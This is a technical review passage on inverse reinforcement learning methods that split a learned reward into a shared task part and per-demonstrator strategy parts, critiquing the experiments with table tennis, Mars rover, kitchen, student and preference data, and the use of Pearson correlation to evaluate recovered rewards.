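FLAIR's clearest advantage is speed. It found a mixture in 77% fewer episodes than AIRL needed to train a policy that fitted the demonstration equally well, and in 79% fewer than MSRD needed. These averages exclude three of the ten AIRL policies and four of the ten MSRD policies, which never matched FLAIR's fit within 10,000 episodes.

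When demonstrations are learned one at a time, later training can overwrite what the task reward had already captured, because AIRL's reward changes as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues found that the task correlation declined slightly as the number of demonstrations grew towards 100. In the equivalent DMSRD experiment, the final correlation was 0.889.

### Learning from recordings alone

AIRL, MSRD and FLAIR all need to run their policies and observe the results. They can't do this with the Curiosity rover, because a program would not be allowed to learn by trial and error on Mars. *DROID* (Dual Reward and policy Offline Inverse Distillation; Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead learns from records of the waypoints that human planners at NASA chose for the rover. It splits both the reward and the policy into shared and individual parts.

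It builds on AVRIL, a method by Chan and van der Schaar. AVRIL learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Training adjusts Q to make the recorded actions probable under the formula

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum covers all available actions b, and β plays the part of an inverse temperature. AVRIL then works out the immediate reward from two successive steps in the recording:

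R(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) - γQ(s', a')

If Q is 5 at both steps and γ = 0.9, the reward is about 0.5. The recordings supply every state and action in these formulas, so the program never has to act. AVRIL also gives each reward a normal distribution instead of a single value and keeps that distribution close to a prior chosen in advance.

DROID splits the reward into a shared part and a part for each strategy, R_i = R0 + S_i, and splits Q the same way. It penalises the size of both strategy parts. The shared Q is trained on everybody's recordings, which is meant to help the policy handle new situations.

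Adding any function of the state to Q leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the recorded demonstrations do not determine the shaping. The prior and the other terms in the loss determine which of the shaped rewards is recovered.

The shared part of Q also need not be the value of the shared reward, R0. Two table-tennis players with the same R0 can expect different amounts of it from the same position because they will play different strokes, so no single function can give the right expectation for both. The loss links only the combined Q to the combined reward, so Q and the reward can be split differently into task and strategy parts.

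Jayanthi and colleagues changed AVRIL by applying the prior to every available action, including those the demonstrators did not take, and by adding a term that raises the reward of each demonstrated action. Together these changes favour a reward that is high for demonstrated actions and close to the prior for all others, which is uncomfortably similar to the degenerate reward that only marks what the demonstrators did. The published formula for the total loss also has inconsistent signs, because it adds the log-probability of the demonstrations, which training should increase, to the penalties on the strategy parts, which training should reduce.

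### DROID's results in simulation and on Mars

For the simulated tests, Jayanthi and colleagues generated 60 trajectories from 20 strategies on two tasks, CartPole (another pole-balancing task) and Lunar Lander, and held out 20 trajectories. They measured how far the policies strayed from the held-out trajectories using the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths followed together from start to finish, so lower is better. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, again from recordings alone, and measured those the same way.

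| Method | CartPole, original policy | CartPole, new policy | Lunar Lander, original policy | Lunar Lander, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AVRIL model | 1.004 | 1.197 | 5.621 | 4.042 |
| One larger AVRIL model | 0.950 | 1.099 | 1.400 | 4.079 |
| Separate AVRIL models | 1.006 | 1.418 | 1.544 | 4.305 |
| Reward split only | 0.584 | 1.403 | 3.476 | 4.870 |
| DROID | 0.412 | 1.441 | 1.158 | 3.438 |

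DROID's original policies were the closest to the demonstrations on both tasks, but on CartPole, new policies trained on its reward were further from the demonstrations than those of any other method in the table. The new policies did give the demonstrated actions a higher probability. The version that split only the reward, an offline adaptation of MSRD, did much worse on Lunar Lander than a larger AVRIL model with no split. Most of DROID's advantage on Lunar Lander must therefore come from sharing information between policies or from the changes to AVRIL.

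The Mars data cover 154 Martian days and 37 planners. Jayanthi and colleagues treated each planner, who had two to five days of data, as a separate strategy. They trained on 117 days and tested on the other 37 days. The task was to choose waypoints on a 64-by-64 grid, using nine features such as the roughness and pitch of the ground and the distance to the goal.

The data give only weak support for 37 different strategies, one for each planner. A statistical comparison found significant differences between seven of the 666 pairs of planners, and five of those seven pairs involved the same person. However, the test could easily have missed real differences because there were so few routes per planner.

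On unseen days, DROID's routes ended at an average distance of 0.277 from the goal, compared with 2.755 for the best alternative and 7.462 for the version that split only the reward. DROID was slightly worse than separate AVRIL models at predicting individual planners' choices, with an average log-likelihood of -18.5 against -17.4. The shared part therefore helped with the planners' common goal but did not improve predictions of their personal styles.

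The rewards did better here than on CartPole. New policies trained on DROID's reward ended 0.433 from the goal, compared with 0.676 for the best alternative. In Jayanthi and colleagues' plots for one randomly chosen day, the task reward was high around the goal and the strategy-only reward was high around the planner's preferred midpoint. The recovered rewards can't be correlated with the planners' true reward, because it is unknown.

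DROID needs no practice, but unlike FLAIR, it again requires the number of strategies and a strategy label for each demonstration.

### Demonstrators who do the task badly

Every method so far treats the demonstrations as the best behaviour available. If beginners supply them, the program learns a reward that favours playing like a beginner. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) combines reward splitting with Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), an earlier technique that Chen, Paleja and Gombolay developed for imperfect demonstrators who all use one strategy. The combined method, called REPRESENT, works in three phases.

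In the first phase, the program applies a version of AIRL to each strategy separately to get an initial reward and policy. It then makes the policy worse on purpose by mixing in random actions at various rates, and records the resulting behavior, which ranges from about as good as the demonstrations to nearly random.

In the second phase, the program scores the recordings with the initial reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between the noise level η and the return:

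σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(-k(η - x0))) + y0

The four constants c, k, x0 and y0 set the curve's height, steepness, position and base. The curve smooths out errors in the initial reward. Suppose two recordings at noise level 0.4 have returns of 70 and 50, and the curve passes through 60 at that level. From then on, the program uses 60 as the return for both.

In the third phase, it jointly trains one task reward, R0, and a strategy-only reward, S_i, for each strategy i. R0 + S_i, summed over each recording, should match the value on that strategy's curve. Because the networks learn what distinguishes better behaviour from worse, they can in principle give a higher score to behaviour that is better than any demonstration.

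This replaces the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal with a much weaker and usually true one, that random actions make them worse. However, a mistake that a demonstrator makes consistently cannot be detected this way. If a player always stands too close to the table, noise disrupts that habit along with the good parts of the player's game, so the habit looks like part of playing well.

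Xue and colleagues also do not mention putting the curves on a common scale. One strategy's initial reward might produce returns between 0 and 100, and another's between 0 and 1,000. The strategy-only rewards would then have to account for this difference in scale, even though it has nothing to do with style.

### A discrimination term that works backwards

The loss in the third phase has three parts: the squared difference between each recording's total reward and the curve, the familiar penalty on the size of the strategy-only rewards, and a discrimination term. Xue and colleagues credit the discrimination term to FLAIR and say it encourages each strategy's reward to give lower scores to the other strategies' demonstrations.

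The formula they print does the opposite. Writing H_i for the return under the combined reward of strategy i, and τ_i and τ_m for trajectories of strategies i and m, the term is the sum over m of

(exp(H_i(τ_i)) - exp(H_i(τ_m)))²

Minimising this term makes the two returns equal, since it is zero only when they match. If strategy i's own demonstration has a return of 1 and the other has a return of 0, the term is (e¹ - e⁰)², or about 2.95. FLAIR's version multiplies the return of the pure demonstration by the mixture weight, which is zero for an unrelated strategy. That leaves only the exponential of the other demonstration's return, so training pushes that return down. The printed formula omits this weight and uses the combined reward instead of FLAIR's strategy-only reward.

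A negative coefficient would reverse the direction, but the program could then lower its loss without limit by widening the gap. The code may contain the missing weight. Xue and colleagues may also have run the formula as written, and it may have helped for a different reason, because making the returns equal would bring the strategies' rewards closer to a common scale.

They tested the effect of removing parts of the loss, using the simulated hopper with two strategies. The figures are the true returns of policies trained on each reward.

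| Version | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 1,316 | 2,893 | 1,692 |
| Without the size penalty | 1,090 | 2,269 | 1,785 |
| Without the discrimination term | 1,214 | 2,000 | 1,633 |

Removing the discrimination term lowered all three returns, so the term was useful, whatever the code computed. Removing the size penalty improved the policy trained on the task reward by about 5%, even though the penalty is the part of the loss that is supposed to direct shared information into the task reward. Xue and colleagues give no spread for these figures, and a 5% difference may well be noise. They also do not report how either change affected the correlation with the true reward.

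### REPRESENT's correlations

Xue and colleagues created imperfect demonstrations by stopping the training of diverse policies early, with two strategies per task. The test trajectories came from policies with different amounts of training, so they ranged from poor to good. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the correlation with the true task reward over five runs.

| Reward | Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Double pendulum |
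|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | REPRESENT | 0.949 ± 0.002 | 0.929 ± 0.003 | 0.999 ± 0.000 |
| Task | MSRD | 0.551 ± 0.071 | 0.709 ± 0.069 | -0.303 ± 0.750 |
| Task | SSRR on all the data | 0.578 ± 0.057 | 0.821 ± 0.058 | -0.269 ± 0.789 |
| Combined, strategy 1 | REPRESENT | 0.938 ± 0.003 | 0.930 ± 0.003 | 0.999 ± 0.000 |
| Combined, strategy 1 | MSRD | 0.653 ± 0.045 | 0.627 ± 0.018 | -0.361 ± 0.668 |
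| Combined, strategy 1 | SSRR on one strategy | 0.933 ± 0.017 | 0.913 ± 0.038 | 0.434 ± 0.825 |
| Combined, strategy 2 | REPRESENT | 0.957 ± 0.004 | 0.928 ± 0.004 | 0.999 ± 0.000 |
| Combined, strategy 2 | MSRD | 0.704 ± 0.142 | 0.656 ± 0.107 | -0.269 ± 0.703 |
| Combined, strategy 2 | SSRR on one strategy | 0.916 ± 0.031 | 0.912 ± 0.024 | 0.946 ± 0.074 |

REPRESENT is more accurate and far more consistent than MSRD. The correlation for its task reward varied by a few thousandths from run to run. On the double pendulum, MSRD's correlation averaged -0.303 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so some runs must have had strongly positive correlations and others strongly negative ones. The negative average therefore does not mean that MSRD reliably learned the reward backwards.

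MSRD reached 0.943 on the hopper in 2020, compared with 0.551 here. The quality of the demonstrations probably explains much of the difference. Because MSRD rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, a much better trajectory can score badly because it differs from them. On the double pendulum, the demonstrations earned about 860 and 1,220, while a good policy earns more than 9,300. A reward that peaks at the level of the demonstrations and then declines could easily correlate negatively with the true reward over a test set that includes good policies.

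The different test trajectories and the apparent rescaling of each strategy's rewards in 2020 may account for some of the rest. Poor demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation, because MSRD had already fallen to 0.586 and 0.401 on two of FLAIR's tasks, which did not use deliberately imperfect demonstrators.

When Xue and colleagues trained SSRR on each hopper strategy separately, its rewards correlated with the true task reward at 0.933 and 0.916, almost as high as REPRESENT's. When they pooled the two strategies, the correlation dropped to 0.578. Most of REPRESENT's improvement over MSRD therefore seems to come from the noise curves and from keeping the strategies apart while fitting them. Xue and colleagues do not report a result for the average of the two separate SSRR rewards. If that average also correlated at about 0.95 with the true task reward, the hopper results would provide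 no evidence that a separate task network helps.

More fundamentally, the table does not test whether REPRESENT separated the task from the strategies. It compares the recovered task reward and the two combined rewards with the same true task reward, and all three correlations are similar (0.929, 0.930 and 0.928 on the half-cheetah, for example). If the method had learned nothing about the strategies and set both strategy-only rewards to zero, the combined rewards would equal the task reward, and all three correlations on the half-cheetah would be 0.929, about as high as those reported.

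A test of the separation would compare each strategy-only reward with the diversity reward that produced the demonstrations, as Chen and colleagues did in 2020. Xue and colleagues could have made this comparison, because they used the same kind of diversity reward. They also gave the program the strategy labels and left inferring those labels to future work.

### Shared prohibitions and personal preferences

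Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, divide behaviour differently. In their method, MOCI, everyone shares a set of forbidden states C, such as walls or water, and each type of person k has a vector of weights w_k on known features. A trajectory that enters a forbidden state has probability zero. The probabilities of the others follow the maximum-entropy formula, where w_k determines the returns and Z, the sum in the denominator, covers only the permitted trajectories. MOCI needs no labels, because it groups the trajectories and fits each type's weights by expectation maximisation, as some of the older clustering methods do. It then looks for states to forbid.

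The candidates are the states that nobody in the data visited. Forbidding one of them removes some trajectories from Z, which makes the observed trajectories more probable. If trajectories through one square account for 20% of Z for every type, forbidding that square multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises its log probability by 0.22. The program keeps forbidding the state with the largest gain until the gain falls below a threshold.

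Shah and colleagues tested this on small grids with two types of simulated agent, one that preferred walking on grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter the water. MOCI recovered both preferences and the water constraint from 20 unlabelled trajectories. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two existing methods that assume all agents have the same preferences.

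Modelling the two types separately contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues restricted MOCI to a single type, its average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types, and the standard deviations were larger than either average. Both types avoided the water, so a model that averages their preferences can still recover that shared preference.

MOCI also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no demonstrator had walked there. This is a stronger form of the problem of shared habits. If every driver in the data avoids a road because it is slow, the program may treat the road as closed. More demonstrations reduced these errors. A higher threshold also reduced them, but risked missing real barriers.

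The shared and personal parts overlap even in this simple setting. Water is both a terrain feature and a forbidden state, and MOCI gave it a negative weight for both types, so the same avoidance is recorded three times, once as a shared rule and once as a personal dislike for each type. The shared part can represent a rule that everyone obeys but not a goal that everyone pursues, so each type's weights have to account for such a goal separately.

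## Experiments and data from real people

Chen and colleagues wrote the true reward for the pendulum task themselves, so they could correlate it with the reward MSRD recovered. No such written reward exists for a person returning a table-tennis ball, and the player may not know how much a safe landing matters compared with a pleasing stroke. Studies with people therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a robot succeeds at the task, whether the learned reward scores successes above failures, or whether people recognise their own style in the result.

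### Table tennis with assigned strokes

In the 2020 study, the ten students guided the robot arm through each of the three strokes on both the forehand and the backhand side. They practised against a ball machine, then made three recordings of each of the six combinations. Chen and colleagues kept only successful returns whose movement closely resembled the assigned stroke.

The differences between the recordings came from the instructions, because the students did not choose their strokes. A strategy-only reward learned from these recordings can describe what topspin looks like, but not whether anyone likes playing it. Discarding unclear strokes also made the three strategies easier to tell apart than they would be if people played as they pleased.

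MSRD learned its rewards from the position of the ball and the joints of the arm. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a robot can strike a ball without returning it. Both also measure the policies trained on the combined rewards, not the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues report no result for AIRL on the robot, so we cannot tell how much splitting the reward contributed.

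To check the task reward more directly, they used it to score nine demonstrations, three of each stroke, and copies of the same recordings that they edited to show a miss. The originals averaged 1.476, with a standard deviation of 0.051, and the edited copies averaged 1.284, with a standard deviation of 0.042. The gap is about four standard deviations, and the test statistic they report is possible only if every demonstration scored higher than its edited copy. The 13% drop means nothing in itself, because the zero and the unit of these scores are arbitrary.

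This is reasonable evidence that the task reward depends on what happens to the ball. The small spread among the originals also suggests that the reward is similar for all three strokes, as a task reward should be. The check didn't include a successful return that looks unlike any of the demonstrations, such as a lob. If the task reward were as low for a good lob as for a miss, it would depend on resemblance to the recordings as well as on success. The check also can't detect a habit that all the demonstrators share, because the edited copies contain the same habit.

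Nine demonstrations is a small number. Ten students recording each of six combinations three times would have produced 180, and nine is the number one student made from one side. Chen and colleagues call the nine "each of the demonstrated trajectories", so the rewards may have come from far fewer than ten people.

### Table tennis with chosen strokes

In the FLAIR study, Chen and colleagues taught 28 college students to play a push, a slice, a topspin stroke and a lob with the robot arm, then recorded five demonstrations of each student's preferred stroke. The robot already had a policy for each stroke, learned from another student who was familiar with the arm. The program made 20 mixtures of these policies. For each participant, it picked the mixture closest to the participant's recordings and the one furthest from them. The researchers also trained a third policy from scratch on each participant's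 recordings, with 20 practice attempts.

The participants came back for a second session and watched the robot play each of the three policies four times, in random order. After every stroke they answered four questions about the task, such as whether the robot knew how to hit the target, and six about style, such as whether it had ignored their preferences. The table shows the average score per question, calculated from the published totals, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better.

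| Policy | Task | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Most distant mixture | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Learned from scratch | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The closest mixture had the highest ratings for both task and style. Its lead in style over the policy learned from scratch is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.032 is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.064. Smoothness may explain part of the lead, since several participants described the policies learned from scratch as "jerky" and "noisy".

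The study tests how FLAIR mixes policies but not the division into task and strategy reward, because the robot never used a learned reward. It learned the four basic strokes by imitation, and FLAIR chooses a mixture without using a reward. When the researchers tried AIRL on the robot with the same 20 practice attempts, AIRL produced no usable policy.

The ratings do show that people can judge task and style separately. Participants gave the most distant mixture a much lower style rating than the policy learned from scratch, but a slightly higher task rating. Researchers could use the same questionnaire to test a split reward by training one policy on the task reward alone and another on the combined reward. They could then check whether players rate the two equally on the task and recognise their own style only in the second. Neither table-tennis study did this, so neither tested whether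 the shared part of the reward is what the players wanted.

One participant said that the robot "performs my strategy even better than I did". This suggests that people's recorded strokes can fall short of the strokes they have in mind, so matching the recordings more closely doesn't always match their preferences better.

### A kitchen task with a known reward

Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on human demonstrations in a task where they knew the true reward because they had set it. A simulated robot arm had to move a kettle to a particular burner, and the reward at each step was the negative of the distance between the kettle and its goal. The experimenters gave the demonstrations themselves, steering the arm from a keyboard. They used two strategies, pushing the body of the kettle and holding its handle. Xue and colleagues report the following true returns, where values closer to zero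 are better.

| Behaviour | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | -122.86 | -174.46 |
| Policy trained on the combined reward | -121.94 | -169.20 |
| Policy trained on the task reward | -106.48 | -106.48 |
| Policy that copies the demonstrations | -467.95 | -528.68 |

The policies trained on the combined rewards outperformed the demonstrations by only 1% to 3%. The single policy trained on the task reward outperformed the better of the two sets of demonstrations by 13%. We would expect this if the task reward had captured the goal and each strategy reduced performance. But for the simulated hopper, the task-reward policy scored between the policies for the two strategies.

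The kitchen results also include no measure of spread, and they compare the method only with copying, so they do not show whether a single reward with no split would have done as well. Since the true reward was known, Xue and colleagues could have calculated its correlation with the learned task reward, but they report correlations only for the three tasks with computer-generated demonstrations.

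Even a high correlation would have shown only agreement with the experimenters' formula, which may differ from what other people want from a kitchen robot. The formula penalises every step that the kettle is away from the burner, so it favours speed. Someone who carries a full kettle slowly to avoid spilling it would get a lower return than someone who shoves it across the stove. The experimenters knew the formula when they gave the demonstrations, but a household user would not.

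### Student and patient records

Records of decisions that people made for their own purposes avoid some of these artificial conditions. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam studies the choices of students using software that teaches probability. Students can solve each problem alone, solve it with the software, or study a worked example. A student who wants to learn the material may choose differently from one who wants to finish quickly.

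Islam's method, EM-EDM, groups the students by expectation maximisation and fits a policy to each group. It can use more than 140 continuous measurements of a student's situation, but it has no part shared between groups, like the older clustering methods. With as few as 24 demonstrations, it predicted students' choices better than four other methods that learn from demonstrations and two that use reinforcement learning.

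Islam interprets the groups as students with different rewards, but good predictions don't establish this. One student may keep choosing worked examples to save time, and another because the problems are too hard. If they make similar choices, the program can put both in one group and still predict their choices well.

Selecting records by learning gain also introduces the researchers' own goal. Islam took the demonstrations from students with high learning gains, so students who wanted only to finish are probably underrepresented. A later method in the dissertation adds students with lower gains but ranks every record by learning gain. Adding these students without the ranking made the policies worse. The ranking helps produce a good teaching policy, but it means the researchers decide in advance what counts as success instead of inferring it from what the students did.

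Islam also applied EM-EDM to three sets of medical records, in which the demonstrators are the clinicians who chose the treatments. Suppose two clinicians have the same goal, but only one can see that a patient is frail, which the record does not mention. They will choose different treatments, and EM-EDM may infer that their rewards differ. Another method in the dissertation lets the reward change partway through a record, for instance as a patient's condition changes, and it predicted decisions better than methods with a fixed reward. This improvement could likewise reflect either a change in what the clinician wants or a change in circumstances that the record leaves out.

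Islam also ran a classroom experiment with 104 undergraduates, which measured test scores rather than resemblance to the demonstrations. Some students made their own choices, but a policy learned from demonstrations by 244 earlier students sometimes overrode them. These students had better final test scores than students whose software chose the type of problem without adapting to them. After adjustment for initial test scores, they also did better than students whose choices were overridden by a reinforcement-learning policy trained on records of 2,716 students. The policy from demonstrations intervened less than half as often as the reinforcement-learning policy. However, it was the same for everyone, so the experiment did not test the grouping. The experiment also measured learning, which is the teachers' goal but may not be every student's.

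### Splitting stated preferences

People can also state what they prefer instead of demonstrating it. Chatbot developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that scores responses accordingly. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split such a model into a part for the whole population and a part for each user. Their method learns from stated preferences, not demonstrations, so a person doesn't need the skill to carry out what they prefer. But the split has the same form as MSRD's:

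reward for user u = eᵀV w̄ + eᵀV δ_u

Here e is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and a response. V contains a few directions in which responses can differ. The weights w̄ are shared by all users, and the weights δ_u are specific to user u. The model predicts choices between two responses using the formula for a maximum-entropy demonstrator at temperature 1. A penalty on the squared size of each part discourages large rewards.

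Eldagla and colleagues first tested the method on 60 simulated users whose tastes they had set in advance. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the response pairs. A single shared reward predicted 52% of unseen choices, barely above chance, while each user's own reward predicted 91%. However, the method matched only about half of the users to the tastes they had been given.

The next experiments used two datasets of real people's choices. PRISM has participants from 75 countries who discussed value-laden topics, and Community Alignment has participants from five countries. On Community Alignment, the method predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. The gain came from the shared part of the reward, since setting every personal part to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, another user's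 reward predicted a person's choices about as well as their own did, whereas with the simulated users this swap lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

A personal part did not improve accuracy for new users either. When the program fitted a personal part to five choices from each of 60 new users, average accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.6% for the shared part alone. With 50 choices per user, accuracy was still slightly lower than with the shared part alone.

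The penalty might have suppressed real personal differences, so Eldagla and colleagues also tried removing it from the personal parts, whose contribution stayed close to zero. This check is weaker than it looks because the choices depend only on the sum of the two parts. If the shared part keeps its penalty, the loss is lowest when the shared part is zero and the personal parts contain the whole reward. Deleting the personal parts would then leave no predictions. Since deleting them made almost no difference, training must have stopped well short of that solution, and the training procedure determined the split. The comparison between a person's own reward and another user's is more convincing because it uses complete rewards, so it doesn't depend on how the program divides them.

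A lack of data may explain the PRISM result, since most people made few choices. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data to contain two groups with opposite tastes. With about 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong difference in a dataset of that size. They acknowledge that weaker preferences, or preferences of another form, could still be present. The list of numbers that represents each response may also omit some of what people disagree about, because it comes from a model built to score a response the same way for everyone. The result therefore doesn't show that people have the same preferences, and it has little bearing on table tennis, where the strokes clearly differ.

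Researchers can check whether a shared part is reproducible without knowing anyone's true reward. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The two rewards' scores for unseen responses had a correlation of 0.92, and each reward predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own reward did. Agreement between datasets was much poorer, so the shared part depends on which people and prompts are in the data. The shared reward from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, while the existing reward model predicted 63.6% without any fitting.

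Finding out what the shared part rewards is harder still. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with 11 named qualities, such as confidence and helpfulness, using examples written by a language model. Seven had a statistically significant but weak relation to it. The results also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For repetition, the relation was positive with one model's examples and negative with another's.

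A shared reward that predicts choices well may still have nothing to do with what people want. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalising reward models. The code formatted every preferred response as plain text and every rejected response as a list with brackets and quotation marks. LoRe predicted about 98% of unseen choices, but its learned rewards had all converged on the punctuation. The unseen choices had the same formatting, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%.

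## Testing a recovered reward by correlation

Adding 7 to a reward or multiplying it by 3 changes its values but not the behaviour it favours, at least when all trajectories have the same length. A comparison between two rewards should therefore give the same result after either change to one of them, and researchers can check whether a given comparison does. Chen and colleagues wrote in the caption of their plot of recovered against true task rewards, "Reward is invariant to shift/scale." Taken literally, this is false, because the reward's values change.

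### What Pearson correlation measures

Most of the simulated tests of splitting methods compare returns using the Pearson correlation, r. For each test trajectory i, let x_i be its true return and y_i its return under the recovered reward. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the test trajectories, then

r = Σ(x_i - x̄)(y_i - ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i - x̄)² × Σ(y_i - ȳ)²]

A trajectory raises the numerator when its two returns are both above average or both below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps r between -1 and 1.

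To see why a shift and a change of scale make no difference, replace every recovered return y_i with ky_i + c. The average becomes kȳ + c, so the distance of each return from the average is

(ky_i + c) - (kȳ + c) = k(y_i - ȳ)

The constant c has disappeared. The numerator is k times as large and the denominator |k| times as large, so r is unchanged if k is positive and changes sign if k is negative. The change of sign is useful because a reward with its sign reversed favours the worst behaviour.

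The square of r measures how well a straight line fits the plot. It is the share of the variance in the recovered returns that a least-squares fit on the true returns accounts for. The pendulum correlations of 0.998 and 0.51 correspond to shares of 99.6% and 26%. Squaring removes the sign, so r² is the same for a good reward and its negative.

Because correlation ignores scale, testing the task reward and the strategy-only reward separately can miss an error in their relative sizes. Suppose a program recovers both perfectly except that the strategy-only reward is 1,000 times too small. Each then has a correlation of 1 with its true counterpart, but the combined reward is almost the same as the task reward alone. If the true task and strategy returns are independent and have equal variance, the recovered combined return has a correlation of only 0.71 with the true one. Researchers who want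 to use the combined reward therefore need to test it too.

### A protocol for the test

A test of a split reward in simulation could go through these steps:

1. Collect trajectories that played no part in training, from every strategy and at every level of skill. Where the task allows, give them all the same start state and the same length.
2. Calculate the return of each trajectory under the true and the recovered task reward, plot one against the other, and calculate r.
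3. Multiply the recovered reward by 3, add 7 to it at every step, and confirm that r is unchanged. Then add 7 for one strategy only, and confirm that r does change.
4. Mark the strategies in different colours on the plot and check that one line fits them all.
5. Correlate each recovered part with both true parts, and the recovered combined reward with the true one.
6. Repeat the whole test on rewards from several training runs.

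For the first step, Chen and colleagues added noise to the policies of several strategies. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, recommend choosing trajectories with qualitatively different behaviour, because trajectories from one region of the environment can't reveal errors in another. Muslimani and colleagues partially trained some programs and took four trajectories each with low, medium and high returns.

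The second half of step 3 checks the analysis, not the reward. A bonus for one strategy is a real error in a task reward, so it should change r. If r stays the same, some part of the analysis is probably rescaling each strategy separately.

The fifth step tests separation. Suppose the true task and strategy returns again vary equally and independently, and the recovered "task" reward is the true task reward plus half the strategy reward. Its correlation with the true task return is 0.89. That looks good, but AIRL reached the same correlation on the hopper without separating the two rewards. The correlation with the true strategy return is 0.45, but should be zero. Chen and colleagues report how well each recovered part matches its true counterpart, but not these cross-correlations.

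A cross-correlation can also be high when the method has worked perfectly, if the two true returns are correlated in the test set. This is likely when the poor trajectories come from adding noise, because random actions lower both returns by spoiling the landing of the ball and the style of the stroke. If the true returns have a correlation of 0.6, the return from a perfectly recovered task reward will also have a correlation of 0.6 with the true strategy return. The remedy is to fit the recovered task return as a weighted sum of both true returns plus a constant. The weight on the strategy return should be close to zero if the method has worked.

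### Pooled and per-strategy correlation

The fourth step matters because a recovered reward can rank the trajectories within every strategy correctly and still fail as a task reward. Suppose pushing and topspin each have three test trajectories, with these returns:

| Strategy | True returns | Recovered returns |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 2, 4, 6 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Topspin | 2, 4, 6 | 110, 120, 130 |

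The correlation r is 1 within each strategy but only 0.16 over all six trajectories. The recovered reward includes a bonus of 100 for topspin, so the worst topspin trajectory scores far above the best push. A robot trained on this reward would learn topspin even if it could only play topspin badly.

Rescaling each strategy's returns separately, as in Chen and colleagues' plot, would raise the pooled correlation here from 0.16 to 1. Step 3 would show whether they rescaled the returns before calculating r, because if they did, a bonus for one strategy would leave r unchanged.

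If they did, the separate rescaling would also remove any fixed bonus for a favoured strategy, so such a bonus could not have lowered AIRL's r to 0.51. The low figure would have to come from errors within strategies, with AIRL's reward giving higher returns to worse trajectories of the same style.

Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose push trajectories have true returns of 2, 4 and 6 and recovered returns of 30, 20 and 10, while topspin trajectories have true returns of 102, 104 and 106 and recovered returns of 130, 120 and 110. The recovered reward ranks the trajectories within each strategy exactly backwards, but r over all six is 0.98 because the gap between the strategies is much larger than the differences within them. A study should therefore report the correlation both pooled and within each strategy. To fit the plot into a convenient range, it can apply the same shift and scale to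 every strategy.

### The range of the test trajectories

The value of r also depends on how much the test trajectories differ in quality. If the recovered return equals the true return plus an unrelated error, then

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true returns and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose e is 5. When the true returns are spread evenly over 0 to 100, σ is 28.9 and r is about 0.985. When they are spread evenly over 90 to 100, σ is 2.89 and r is 0.50. The reward is just as accurate in both tests.

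A researcher can therefore raise r by adding terrible trajectories to the test set. Telling a fallen pendulum from an upright one is easy, but a program that trains on the reward will eventually have to choose between good trajectories. An r of 0.998 over a wide range would fall to about 0.84 over a tenth of that range if the errors stayed the same size. The typical distance of the points from the line, in units of true return, would be 5 for both ranges in this example, so it helps to report that distance next to r.

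Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* how much the choice of trajectories can matter. They learned rewards for the maze task of Fu and colleagues by four methods: regression on the true reward's values, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, AIRL with access to the action, and AIRL without it. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near a point far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared each reward's returns with the true returns on trajectories from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

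They report the results as a *Pearson distance*, √((1 - r)/2), which runs from 0 when r is 1 to 1 when r is -1. Converted back to correlations, the results are:

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Comparisons | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.999 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.397 | 0.453 | 0.885 |
| AIRL, state and action | -0.290 | -0.043 | -0.859 |
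| Mirage | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

The correlation for the reward learned from comparisons dropped from 0.999 on random trajectories to 0.741 on expert ones. Expert trajectories probably have a narrower range of returns, which would explain at least part of the drop. AIRL's state-only reward could be called poor or fairly good depending on the column.

Mirage is the most worrying row. Random trajectories rarely reach the false goal and expert ones almost never do, so Mirage's correlation is nearly perfect on both. The mixture reaches the false goal more often, but r is still 0.945, about the same as MSRD's 0.943 on the hopper. A correlation this high therefore doesn't rule out a reward that is highest in the wrong place.

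### Correlating steps or whole trajectories

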